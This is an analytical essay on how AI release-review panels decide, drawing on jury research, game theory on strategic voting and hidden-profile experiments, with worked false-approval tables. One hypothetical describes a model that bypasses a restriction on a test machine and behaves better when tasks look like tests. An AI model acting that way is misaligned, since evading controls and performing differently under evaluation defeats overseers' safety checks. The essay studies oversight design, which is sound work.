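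The likely cause is the standard of proof. Criminal jurors must acquit unless the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. When a jury is evenly split, the jurors who favor acquittal therefore have the easier argument to make, because a single reasonable doubt is enough. In their own experiment, MacCoun and Kerr found that juries acquitted more often under this standard than under the "preponderance of the evidence" standard of civil trials, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

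The burden of proof is thus part of the decision scheme, even though it is not a rule about votes. It also affects the opinions that members bring to the discussion. In a study of London residents, the proportion of jurors who favoured a guilty verdict after deliberating differed by between 4% and 23% depending on which of three standards they had heard. Even small changes in wording can have an effect. In another experiment, jurors told that they must be "firmly convinced" of guilt discussed the evidence more and convicted less often when the prosecution's case was weak, but the wording made no difference when the case was strong.

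On a release panel, the asymmetry could favour either verdict, depending on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must prove that the system is safe, blocking corresponds to acquittal, so an evenly divided panel will tend to block. The panel will tend to approve if objectors must instead prove that the system is dangerous.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a six-member panel behaves exactly like the six-member mock juries, and its members again have a p_D of 0.25 and a p_S of 0.8.

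| Who has the burden, and type of system | Approved | Blocked | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove safety, dangerous | 5.0% | 81.3% | 13.7% |
| Developer must prove safety, safe | 70.6% | 11.7% | 17.7% |
| Objectors must prove danger, dangerous | 16.8% | 62.4% | 20.8% |
| Objectors must prove danger, safe | 86.0% | 3.1% | 10.9% |

The panel makes more than three times as many false approvals when objectors have the burden of proof than when the developer does, although its members start with the same opinions. The default for a hung panel may widen the gap. An organisation that requires proof of danger would naturally release a system when the panel hangs, which raises the false approval rate to 37.6%. If the developer has the burden and a hung panel blocks release, the rate stays at 5.0%, but the panel fails to release 29.4% of safe systems.

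These figures keep p_D and p_S fixed, which is unrealistic. Reviewers told to look for proof of danger may privately favour approval when they only suspect it. If this raised p_D from 0.25 to 0.4, the panel would approve 36% of dangerous systems outright, not counting any it released by default. On the other hand, "beyond reasonable doubt" is an unusually strict standard. A panel that asks only whether safety or danger is more likely should show a weaker asymmetry.

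### Evidence from real juries

Mock juries may also exaggerate the asymmetry. Of the ten juries in Kalven and Zeisel's data that split evenly on the first ballot, half convicted. In a later field study by Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay, 71% of 24 evenly split juries convicted, compared with 15% of the evenly split mock juries of six. In *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004) found no sign of a bias towards leniency in 79 criminal trials in Indiana.

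Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, replied that the way researchers had coded the field data tended to hide the asymmetry in favour of acquittal. After correcting for this in three field studies, they found the asymmetry, but it was weaker than in mock juries. They suggest that the evidence clearly favours one side more often in real trials than in experiments, where researchers choose close cases. They add that if real juries showed no asymmetry, one would have to ask whether jurors were applying the reasonable-doubt standard at all.

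Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers who made the correction were the ones who first proposed the asymmetry, and the field data include few evenly split juries. The threefold difference in false approvals is probably best treated as an upper estimate. If the release panel's members ignored the burden of proof in its charter, that burden would affect the outcome mainly through the default after a deadlock.

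Comparisons with judges give some indirect evidence of leniency. Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges in about 3,500 trials what they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases, the jury was more lenient in 19%, and the judge was more lenient in 3%. According to *Judge Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, a partial replication, Kalven and Zeisel attributed most disagreements to different readings of reasonable doubt, different assessments of the evidence, and jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law. Only the first concerns the burden of proof, so the gap in leniency cannot isolate its effect.

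Deadlock is rarer in court than in the laboratory. The National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries* puts the hung rate for real jury trials at about 6%, compared with 23% for the pooled six-member mock juries. Mock juries typically have 30 minutes to agree, and researchers prefer cases that divide people. A release panel with several weeks and a movable deadline may deadlock at a rate closer to 6%, but a panel that must decide before a product launch may not.

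### From jurors to reviewers

Jurors are lay people who meet for one case, and studies consistently find that they understand their legal instructions poorly. Expert reviewers should understand the standard they apply better, and unlike jurors, they can ask for more tests. It is less clear that they resist a majority better than jurors do when nobody can demonstrate the right answer. Reviewers who have to keep working together also have reasons to give in that jurors don't have.

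Most of the mock juries chose between two verdicts, so their results fit easily into a decision matrix but do not cover compromise verdicts. If a release panel can approve a system with conditions, that option may attract compromise votes, as second-degree murder did in Massachusetts. Members who wanted to block the system and members who wanted to approve it could agree on a conditional release that few of them favoured at the start. If the system is dangerous and the conditions do not contain the danger, the panel has made a false approval that a simple count of initial votes for and against would not have predicted.

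The jury studies cannot provide false approval rates, because researchers seldom know which verdict is correct. *Inside the Jury* treats second-degree murder as the correct verdict partly because the original jury reached it, but Saltzburg argues that a reasonable jury could have returned any of the four verdicts. The original verdict may also have been a compromise that the unanimity rule encouraged. Some studies of jury size avoid the problem by defining the correct verdict as the one that most people in the population would choose. That definition would not help a panel if most reviewers had missed the same fault.

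The experiments estimate D. Calculating error rates from it also requires p_D and p_S, measured on systems later shown to be dangerous or safe, and both may depend on the setting in which they are measured. *Effects of Consensus Requirements and Multiple Decisions on Mock Juror Verdict Preferences* (Davis, Holt and colleagues, 1981) compared 618 students on six-person juries with 41 who deliberated alone. Those who expected to have to agree on a group verdict were individually more inclined towards a guilty verdict. An organisation that tested its reviewers one at a time might therefore get the wrong p_D for the same people on a panel, even if none of them voted strategically.

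## Unanimous juries in game theory and in the laboratory

A voting rule can change how members vote. In the mock juries, lone dissenters mostly gave way during discussion. Game theorists have described a reason a member might drop an objection before anyone has argued against it.

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled jurors who all want the correct verdict. Each juror has a private impression of the evidence, called a signal, which may be wrong, and votes without talking to the others. If conviction requires unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who believes the defendant is innocent can therefore reason that, if their vote matters, the others probably saw evidence of guilt and their own belief is probably mistaken. The juror then votes to convict.

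When a release panel must be unanimous to approve a system, approval corresponds to conviction, because each requires every vote. A dangerous system corresponds to an innocent defendant, and a false approval to a wrongful conviction. The worry is that reviewers who have seen signs of danger will vote to approve the system anyway.

### The pivotal-vote calculation

Suppose five panel members each receive a signal that is correct 80% of the time, whether the system is dangerous or safe. Half of all systems are dangerous, and the members' errors are independent. Each member would release a system they thought more likely to be safe than dangerous.

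A member who knows only their own worrying signal thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is safe. Each reassuring signal multiplies the odds of safety by 4 and each worrying one divides them by 4, so if the other four members have all seen reassuring signals, the odds are 64 to 1, or a 98.5% chance of safety. If the others vote sincerely, meaning that they follow their own signals, the worried member should approve.

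However, if every worried member approved, the panel would release everything and four approvals would be no evidence of safety. A worried member should then block. In the stable outcome, worried members approve with some probability s, strictly between 0 and 1, and block otherwise. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium, which means that no member can do better by changing strategy, given what the others do.

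Reassured members always approve, so each member approves a safe system with probability 0.8 + 0.2s and a dangerous one with probability 0.2 + 0.8s. A worried member will mix only if approving and blocking are equally good, which requires even odds of safety when the other four approve:

(0.2 ÷ 0.8) × ((0.8 + 0.2s) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8s))⁴ = 1

The first term is the odds of safety given the member's own signal, and the second is the evidence from the other four approvals. The solution is s = 0.56, so worried members approve more often than they block.

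| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity to approve, sincere votes | 0.03% | 32.8% |
| Unanimity to approve, strategic votes | 11.1% | 62.8% |
| Majority, sincere votes | 5.8% | 94.2% |

Strategic voting makes false approvals under unanimity about 350 times more common, and the panel now makes both errors more often than a majority panel. In the notation of the earlier sections, the unanimity rule alone has raised p_D from 0.2 to 0.64 and p_S from 0.8 to 0.91. Members of the majority panel have no reason to vote strategically. They are pivotal when the other four split 2–2, and an even split gives no evidence about whether the system is dangerous, so they follow their own signals.

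Feddersen and Pesendorfer also show that adding jurors can make wrongful convictions more likely. With the same signals, when members vote strategically under the unanimity rule, the false approval rate is 7.9% for three members, 11.1% for five and 13.7% for eleven, and it approaches about 16% for very large panels. If members voted sincerely, the rate would fall towards zero as the panel grew. Each added member could object, but also makes the others more willing to approve.

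According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in 2000 that the same predictions hold when jurors vote one after another, so voting in turn does not remove the problem. A worried member who votes last and has seen four colleagues approve is in the situation that members voting in secret have to imagine.

### Why the members' caution matters

The 11% figure assumes that members will approve a system whenever they see more than a 50% chance that it is safe. That is a low standard for a high-risk system. A member who thinks a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection should demand a 90% chance. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, so the right-hand side of the equation becomes 9 instead of 1, and this member needs stronger evidence from the others before approving.

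| Chance of safety that members demand | Worried members who approve | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 11.1% | 62.8% |
| 75% | 33% | 2.2% | 48.8% |
| 90% | 18% | 0.5% | 40.7% |
| 99% | 0% | 0.03% | 32.8% |

Members who demand 99% confidence that a system is safe vote sincerely, because four reassuring signals against their own worrying one would bring them only to 98.5%. Unanimity therefore gives the protection it seems to offer on paper only when the members are themselves extremely cautious. An organisation that adopts unanimity to avoid false approvals loses most of that protection if it appoints reviewers who would release anything that is probably safe.

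At a 90% standard, unanimity does prevent more false approvals than majority rule. Members of the majority panel would also vote strategically, but this time about 14% of the reassured members would vote to block, because a member's vote is pivotal only when two colleagues have voted to block. The panel would approve 3.9% of dangerous systems and 82% of safe ones. But both rules are worse for these members than requiring four of five votes to approve. Under that rule, everyone would vote sincerely, and the panel would approve 0.7% of dangerous systems and 74% of safe ones.

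Strategic members vote sincerely when the rule is as strict as the chance of safety they require before approving a system warrants. For this panel, that rule is majority if they require a chance between 20% and 80%, four of five between 80% and 98.5%, and unanimity between 98.5% and 99.9%. These boundaries are the points at which the cost ratio κ makes a stricter rule worthwhile. If members and the organisation weigh the two errors alike, strategic members therefore vote sincerely under the rule that is best when sincere voting is assumed.

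### Testing the prediction without discussion

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put people in the position of these jurors. They secretly chose one of two jars, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with three red and seven blue. Each participant privately drew one ball and voted on which jar it came from, and everyone in the group earned more if the group was right. Groups of three or six decided either by majority or under a rule that required a unanimous vote for one of the verdicts, the equivalent of conviction. Some groups took a straw poll before the final vote.

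A ball matches its jar 70% of the time, so the same equation gives predictions for the groups that had to be unanimous and took no straw poll. It predicts that participants whose ball pointed to "innocent" would vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The observed rates were 36% and 48%. Many people voted against their own evidence, and more did so in the larger groups, but the increase was much smaller than predicted.

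The group verdicts fitted the theory less well. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. This contradicts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory only for groups of six, where it predicts more wrongful convictions under unanimity (19%) than when four votes are enough to convict (about 7%). For groups of three, the theory also predicts fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity (14%) than under majority rule (22%).

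A modest change in individual behaviour can overturn the prediction for groups of six because a conviction requires all six votes. If participants with an "innocent" ball vote to convict 48% of the time instead of 65%, and those with a "guilty" ball always vote to convict, the wrongful conviction rate falls from 19% to 6.5%. The groups would also convict only 36% of guilty defendants instead of 52%. Occasional mistakes by people with a "guilty" ball lower both conviction rates further, since a single vote to acquit prevents a conviction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people respond to incentives but make errors, less often when an error would reduce their expected payoff more.

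The experiment supports the claim that unanimity makes people more willing to approve, but not the claim that it leads to more false approvals than majority rule. For a release panel, the 0.03% figure for sincere voting is probably too low and the 11% figure for strategic voting is probably too high, at least when the members' standard is 50%. Unlike reviewers, participants also knew exactly how accurate each signal was. A reviewer who thinks colleagues have read the file carelessly, or share the same blind spots, should infer less from their approval.

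### When a hung jury leads to a new trial

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a jury that fails to agree on conviction acquits. American criminal juries mostly do not work that way. Povilonis (2026), in *Nonunanimous Acquittals*, reports that 49 states require unanimity both to convict and to acquit in serious criminal cases. A hung jury causes a mistrial, and the prosecution can usually try again. (Oregon is the exception, because ten of its twelve jurors can acquit.)

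*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added the possibility of a mistrial to the model. Sincere voting then becomes an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

To see why, suppose that the five-member panel needs all five votes for either verdict, that a new panel replaces a hung one until some panel decides, and that members again have a 50% standard. A worried member is now pivotal both when the other four all approve and when they all block. If the others vote sincerely, they are about four times as likely to all block as to all approve, since a system that worries one member probably worries the rest.

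If the other four approve, joining them releases a system that has a 1.5% chance of being dangerous. Blocking instead hangs the panel and passes the system on to new panels, whose eventual verdict will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If the other four block, which is more likely, an approving vote would hang the panel and cause delay without making the final verdict any more accurate. Blocking is therefore better in both situations, unless the other four approve and delay does too much harm. So the worried member should vote sincerely.

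The process would approve about 0.1% of dangerous systems and 99.9% of safe ones, after three panels on average. Like the earlier figures for replacement panels, these assume that the panels are independent. Coughlan's argument also depends on treating a hung panel differently from a rejection. If the charter blocks any system that fails to get five approvals, a lone approving vote no longer changes the outcome when the other four members vote to block. The worried member is then pivotal only when everyone else approves, and again has an incentive to approve. The default after a deadlock therefore affects how members vote as well as what happens to systems they cannot agree on.

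### Talking before the vote

Coughlan also let members take a non-binding straw poll and see the totals before voting. If they all have the same standard, nobody has a reason to mislead the others, and after an honest poll everyone knows how many signals were reassuring. They then agree on the verdict, so the voting rule makes no difference. A five-member panel with a 50% standard would release any system with at least three reassuring signals, approving 5.8% of dangerous systems and 94.2% of safe ones, even if its charter required unanimity. With a 90% standard, it would require at least four reassuring signals and approve 0.7% of dangerous systems and 74% of safe ones. Honest discussion would undo nearly all the harm that strategic voting does under unanimity.

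In the jar experiment, straw polls worked less well than this. According to the summary in *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006), participants tended to reveal their signals, but less fully than Coughlan's theory predicts.

Gerardi and Yariv's theory allows any kind of discussion and any mixture of preferences. They prove that once members can talk, every voting rule except the two unanimity rules makes the same set of outcomes possible. For the five-member panel, requiring two, three or four approvals would be equivalent in this sense. Requiring all five, or only one (so that blocking takes a unanimous vote), can rule out some of those outcomes but cannot add new ones.

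The result holds because the members can reach any outcome possible under one of the intermediate rules by settling the verdict during the discussion and then all voting for it. No member gains by voting differently, because when all five vote the same way, one changed vote cannot alter the verdict if the threshold is two, three or four. Whether members are honest in the discussion then depends on how their information affects the verdict, not on the threshold. Under unanimity to approve, one member can still block a release, so the members can approve a system only when each of them prefers approval given what the discussion has revealed.

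Gerardi and Yariv give an example with four jurors, which can be recast as a release panel. Two members approve a system if they think the chance that it is safe is above 40%, and the other two require more than 60%. Each member gets a signal that is right 75% of the time. One possible policy is to release a system when at least two of the first three members have reassuring signals. If release takes two approvals, the panel can follow this policy without discussion, because the first three can vote according to their own signals while the fourth, a cautious member, always votes against release. If release takes three approvals, the fourth member would always have to approve, and would refuse after a worrying signal. With discussion, the policy works under either threshold, because all four can vote for the outcome that the first three signals imply.

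This result might help to explain why the mock juries reached such similar verdicts under different rules, although many of those comparisons involved unanimity, which the theorem excludes. The theorem also covers only which outcomes are possible, and two panels with the same possible outcomes may still reach different ones. Some of these outcomes are strange. In an example from Gerardi and Yariv, nine members of a jury of twelve firmly prefer acquittal, yet all twelve vote to convict because no single vote would change the verdict. If members never vote against their own firm preference, the rules do differ, because this jury convicts when three votes are enough and acquits when four are needed.

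Gerardi and Yariv exclude such cases by assuming that the others' information could persuade any member either way, and that each member's own information sometimes matters. The equivalence then holds even if nobody uses a voting strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another. A release panel would not meet these assumptions if one member would oppose, or approve, every release whatever the evidence.

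Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested these ideas in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Groups of nine decided between two jars under rules ranging from simple majority to unanimity. In some groups everyone wanted the correct answer, while in others some participants earned extra for one of the two answers. When participants could not communicate, the rules led to different results, much as the theory of strategic voting predicts. When they could chat freely before voting, results differed much less between rules and the groups made better decisions. Participants were mostly truthful with one another about their signals, even when their interests conflicted.

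This is the best laboratory evidence that discussion weakens the effect of a voting rule, and it covers unanimity, which Gerardi and Yariv's theorem does not. However, participants needed only a moment to report the colour of a ball. Explaining a doubt about a safety test takes longer, and colleagues may not understand it or never hear it.

### When members have different standards

Members of a release panel may well disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A product reviewer might approve a system at a lower probability of safety than a security reviewer would. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) examine how such disagreement affects honest discussion.

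In their example, adapted to a release panel, three members each have one signal. Cautious members want to release a system only if all three signals are reassuring, while lenient members want to release it if at least one is. Suppose a lenient member has a worrying signal and must decide what to report in a straw poll. If approval must be unanimous, the report can change the verdict only when both colleagues have reassuring signals and at least one of them is cautious. An honest report would then block a system that the lenient member wants to release, so the member does better by lying. Lying carries no risk, because a lenient member who learns that all the signals are worrying can still block the system alone.

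Majority rule removes this safeguard. Suppose a lenient member with a worrying signal reports a reassuring one, and both colleagues are also lenient and have worrying signals. The colleagues believe the report, outvote the member who lied, and release a system that all three would have blocked had they known every signal was worrying. Lying helps when both colleagues are cautious and have reassuring signals. If signals are 80% accurate and each colleague is equally likely to be cautious or lenient, a lenient member with a worrying signal has a 13% chance of being in the first situation and a 4% chance of being in the second, so honesty is better. The same argument in reverse applies to cautious members with reassuring signals. Everyone has reason to be honest as long as the chance that a given colleague is cautious is between about 36% and 64%.

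This works only because members are unsure of one another's standards. If they know that their standards differ, Coughlan's model doesn't guarantee honest discussion under any rule. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that fully honest discussion is possible under unanimity only if everyone knows that the members would always agree after sharing their information. Every other rule also allows full honesty whenever unanimity does, and majority rule sometimes allows it when unanimity does not.

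The theorem is about full honesty, but a partly honest discussion can still be useful. In a two-person model by Ulrich Doraszelski, Gerardi and Francesco Squintani, which Gerardi and Yariv cite, members with different preferences share some of their information, and talking improves the decision.

The argument also assumes that each member already has all the evidence they will ever get. Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, instead model a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members vote for one option. In their model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. The Massachusetts mock juries also deliberated longer under unanimity. But Gerardi and Yariv report that Alan Blinder and John Morgan found no significant difference between unanimity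 and majority rule in how long groups waited to decide when solving a statistical puzzle and a monetary policy problem. A panel that can order more tests may have more to gain from unanimity than one that must decide on the evidence it already has.

### What carries over to a release panel

Jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model vote silently and simultaneously. The model fits a sign-off procedure in which five managers each approve a release on a form, without conferring, better than it fits a panel that meets and talks, which it describes poorly. A manager who sees a worrying result but assumes that the other four would object if the problem were serious reasons much like a juror in the model. The argument also applies to panel members who keep a doubt to themselves during the meeting.

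For panels that do talk, shared standards matter more than the voting threshold. An organisation could try to create these standards by stating in the charter how likely a system must be to be safe, so that members argue about the evidence and set aside their own tolerance for risk. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring members to disclose their biases before the discussion works against full honesty, because honesty depends on members not knowing who is in the majority.

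Repeated meetings have much the same effect as disclosure. After a dozen decisions, members know who is cautious and who is lenient, so the uncertainty that encouraged honesty under majority rule is gone. But repetition also gives members a reputation to protect, which these one-off models leave out. A reviewer caught concealing a bad test result will have less influence on the next case. Written evidence also helps, because colleagues can check a test log but not a private impression, though the log is of little use if the only person who has read it chooses not to disclose what it contains.

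The models also assume that members care only about the verdict. Gerardi and Yariv say that a juror's satisfaction depends on the outcome and not on who voted for it. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), an article about Feddersen's research, suggests that people may have other motives and reports that Feddersen had begun to study ethically minded voters. Reviewers who sign their names may care a great deal about how they voted. If a released system later causes harm, a reviewer on record as having approved it against their own evidence is in a worse position than one who objected. This gives worried members an incentive to block a release even when they suspect that the others are right, and the organisation can strengthen that incentive by recording each member's vote and reasons.

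## Discussion experiments: unshared evidence and pressure to agree

A reviewer who votes honestly can still object only to problems they know about. Discussion should help, because members can share what they have found. But it can also lead members to drop a sound objection because they are outnumbered. Psychologists have studied both effects, mostly in groups of students.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the best-known experiment. Groups of four had to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile contained 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad.

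In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In the others, each member read ten facts about each candidate, eight that everyone had and two that nobody else in the group saw. Each of these members knew only two of A's eight good points but all four of the bad ones. Together, the four members still had every fact, and Stasser and Titus warned them that their information might differ.

| | Everyone read everything | Facts divided, favouring B | Facts divided, half the members steered to B and half to C |
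|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

Overall, 15 of the 18 fully informed groups chose A, but only 7 of the 38 groups (18%) with divided facts did. All seven had at least two members who preferred A from the start. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement between supporters of B and C to bring out A's merits, but it did not.

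In 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, the winner was the candidate with the most initial support, or one of two tied for it. A decision matrix in which the largest faction wins therefore fits these groups well. If release panels behaved the same way, discussion would mostly fail to separate a panel whose members each hold part of the case against a system from a panel that starts from the same split but has nothing to report.

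"Best" here means only that A had more of the qualities students said they wanted. The facts were also minor, such as a candidate's views on dormitory visiting hours. A reviewer is more likely to remember and mention an alarming test result.

### Three reviewers with one warning each

Suppose the five-member panel includes a biology reviewer, a cyber reviewer and an alignment reviewer, who checks whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended. The biology reviewer has seen the model correct a mistake in a dangerous laboratory protocol. The cyber reviewer has seen it bypass a restriction on a test machine. The alignment reviewer has seen signs that it behaves better when a task looks like a test. Each considers their own finding tolerable, so the panel begins 5–0 for approval. Together, the findings suggest a capable model that can evade some controls and whose good test results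 may be misleading.

No approval threshold would stop this panel from approving the system, because a 5–0 vote satisfies even a unanimity rule. The outcome depends on what the members say to one another.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons why the warnings may not come up. Members tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that more people know has more chances of being mentioned. To illustrate the second reason, if each member who knows a fact has a 40% chance of raising it, a reassuring result that all five have read comes up 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), while the biology reviewer's warning comes up 40% of the time. At least one of the three warnings comes up 78% of the time, but all three come up only 6% of the time (0.4³). The panel therefore does reasonably well if any single warning is enough to change its mind, and very badly if members can see the danger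 only by combining all three. If the agenda included a turn for each specialist to report their most worrying finding, and this raised the chance of each warning coming up from 40% to 90%, all three would come up 73% of the time.

Psychologists call a case like this a hidden profile, because the best option is hidden until members combine their facts. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone knew everything. Financial incentives do not seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, a later hidden-profile experiment, researchers paid members according to the quality of the group's choice, and most groups still chose an inferior option.

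Researchers disagree about how much it would help to get every fact mentioned. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information its members discussed, although they spent more time on what they all knew. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information and then, instead of a discussion, the record of one in which every fact came out. Participants still hardly ever solved the hidden profile, apparently because they read the new facts in light of a preference they had already formed.

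This makes it harder to estimate D for a release panel. The method needs each reviewer's verdict before the meeting, but reviewers who have committed to a verdict may give less weight to what others say. A panel could ask for written findings first and collect private verdicts only after everyone has read them. It would then measure the split later and lose some information about the effect of the discussion.

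It may also matter whether the members know one another. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a crime to solve. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had different clues. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while familiar groups tended to pool their information. This is a reason to keep the same specialists on a panel from one case to the next. The game-theoretic argument against doing so is that members who know each other's standards have more reason to slant what they report.

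Replacing the people with AI models would not remove the problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes hidden-profile tasks for groups of language models. A single model can solve each task when it has all the facts, so any shortfall in the group must come from the exchange between models. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups of models repeat many of the failures found in human groups.

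### When one member can convince the rest

In the experiments so far, nobody could prove that their choice was right. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis turned Laughlin's idea of a shared standard for checking answers into four conditions under which a member can:

1. The group agrees on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as algebra.
2. The group has enough information to solve it within that system.
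3. Members who cannot find the answer themselves know enough to recognise it when they see it.
4. Members who have the answer also have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

Mathematics problems can meet all four. But even when a question has a right answer, one correct member is often not enough for the group to accept it. *Group Problem Solving*, course notes from the University of Oregon, describes the usual pattern as "truth-supported wins", in which the group accepts the answer once two members have it. The exception is puzzles that people solve in a flash of insight, where one correct member is usually enough.

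This difference greatly affects how often a release panel approves a dangerous system. Suppose the five members with a p_D of 0.25 and a p_S of 0.8 decide by majority, and anyone who opposes a dangerous system can prove the danger. The panel's false approval rate falls from 10.4% to 0.1%, because it now errs only when all five members miss the danger. If it takes two objectors to convince the others, the rate is 1.6%. If one is enough but each objector's proof succeeds only half the time, it is about 3%. In all three cases the panel still approves 94.2% of safe systems, as long as nobody can convince the others of a danger that does not exist. Changing the voting threshold alone cannot achieve both a false approval rate this low and an approval rate this high for safe systems.

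A dangerous output that a reviewer can reproduce during the meeting, such as working attack code, comes close to meeting the four conditions. A virology result may fail the third condition, because the cyber reviewer may be unable to tell a useful answer from a harmless one. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because if members worry that the model behaves differently under test, more test results may not settle the question. Members may also disagree about how much help to an attacker counts as dangerous, so the first condition fails unless the charter defines the threshold.

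The fourth condition concerns people's motives as well as their skills. Nate Meikle, who studies expertise in teams, points out in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (University of Kansas, 2022) that a member may want both to find the right answer and to please the boss. A reviewer employed by the developer could be able to demonstrate a danger but have no reason to try.

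An objector can prove that a system is dangerous with one reproducible failure. Members who favour approval can rarely refute an objector, because no number of passed tests proves that the system is safe. They can only argue that the objection is too weak, or wait for the objector to tire of arguing.

### Opinions that move round by round

Davis's matrix goes straight from the initial split to the verdict. Two extensions published in 1981 follow opinions as they change. In Norbert Kerr's social transition schemes, a matrix T takes the place of D. Each row of T is the current split, each column is the split one round later, and the entries are the probabilities of moving from one to the other. A round might be a ballot or a quarter of an hour of talk. The probabilities of the splits after r rounds are

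πT^r

where π is again the row of initial probabilities. This form assumes that T is the same in every round and that only the current split matters. Neither need be true. A lone objector who has just watched an ally give in may be under more pressure than one who was alone from the beginning.

For the five-member panel, suppose that all five must approve and that a lone objector yields with probability 0.3 in each of five rounds. Nobody else changes their mind. The objector is still holding out at the end with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168, and so yields with probability 0.832. (Lone dissenters in the pooled mock juries gave way about as often.) The panel approves a dangerous system if all five favour it at the start, or if four do and the fifth yields:

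0.0010 + 0.0146 × 0.832 = 0.0132

False approvals rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. They would reach 1.5% with ten rounds instead of five, and 1.6% with no limit, the same as under a four-of-five rule. A chair who prolongs the meeting until everyone agrees is gradually changing the voting rule, even if no new evidence arrives.

Stasser and Davis's interaction sequence model, from the same year, adds each member's certainty. A member can lose confidence before changing sides, and the chance of each step depends on how many colleagues are on each side. If the lone objector starts certain, has a 0.3 chance per round of becoming unsure, and once unsure has a 0.3 chance per round of yielding, they yield within five rounds only 47% of the time. The false approval rate is then 0.8%.

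The table compares these panels with variations on them. The third row adds a 0.1 chance per round that one of two objectors gives in, leaving the other alone.

| Five-member panel | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, nobody yields | 0.1% | 32.8% |
| Unanimity, lone objector yields (0.3 per round) | 1.3% | 66.8% |
| Unanimity, pairs of objectors can also break up | 3.1% | 70.9% |
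| Unanimity, lone objector starts out certain | 0.8% | 52.1% |
| Unanimity, lone objector yields less often if the system is dangerous (0.1 per round) | 0.7% | 66.8% |
| Four of five, vote before discussion | 1.6% | 73.7% |

Pairs of dissenters matter because a dangerous system is six times as likely to start with a 3–2 majority for approval as with a 4–1 majority. Even a small chance of breaking up a pair more than doubles false approvals. The panel in the third row makes both kinds of error more often than a panel that requires four votes and never discusses the system.

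The second and fifth rows show the difference between agreement and learning. In the second row, the objector yields at the same rate whether the system is dangerous or safe, so discussion adds no information. The panel behaves exactly as if it chose a rule at random before each case, using the four-of-five rule 83% of the time and strict unanimity the rest of the time. Whatever the cost ratio κ, it can never do better than the better of those two rules, so the organisation could do at least as well by adopting that rule without discussion.

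In the fifth row, the objector holds out more often when the system really is dangerous, perhaps because colleagues can explain away a false alarm but not a real fault. At a κ of 10, this panel's loss is 0.40, slightly below the 0.42 of the best fixed threshold, the four-of-five rule. So discussion helps when the way people change their minds depends on whether the system is dangerous, but it produces only agreement when the way they change depends only on who is outnumbered. An organisation can't observe this directly, but it can ask members who changed their minds to write down which piece of evidence persuaded them. If most can't name one, the second row probably describes the panel better.

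### What a unanimity rule does after a bad decision

Strict rules can also make a panel slow to admit a mistake. In 1993, Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori, who ran the mock-jury experiment with subgroups, published a study of groups that learned a decision they had made was going badly. Groups with an assigned unanimity rule were more likely to persist with the decision than groups that decided by majority. Esser (1998), in *Alive and well after 25 years*, counts this among the evidence that poor procedures contribute to groupthink, Irving Janis's term for groups suppressing criticism to stay in agreement. Members who had to argue one another into a common position may be reluctant to reopen it, though other explanations are possible.

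A release panel is in this situation when reports of harm arrive after it has approved a system. The default is now that the system stays in use. If the charter requires unanimity for every decision, one member can block a withdrawal, just as one member could have blocked the release. Five members with the same p_D of 0.25 would all want to withdraw a dangerous system only 24% of the time, but a majority would want to 90% of the time. Members who approved the system may be less willing to withdraw it than these figures assume. A panel that needs unanimity to approve should therefore have a separate, lower threshold for withdrawal.

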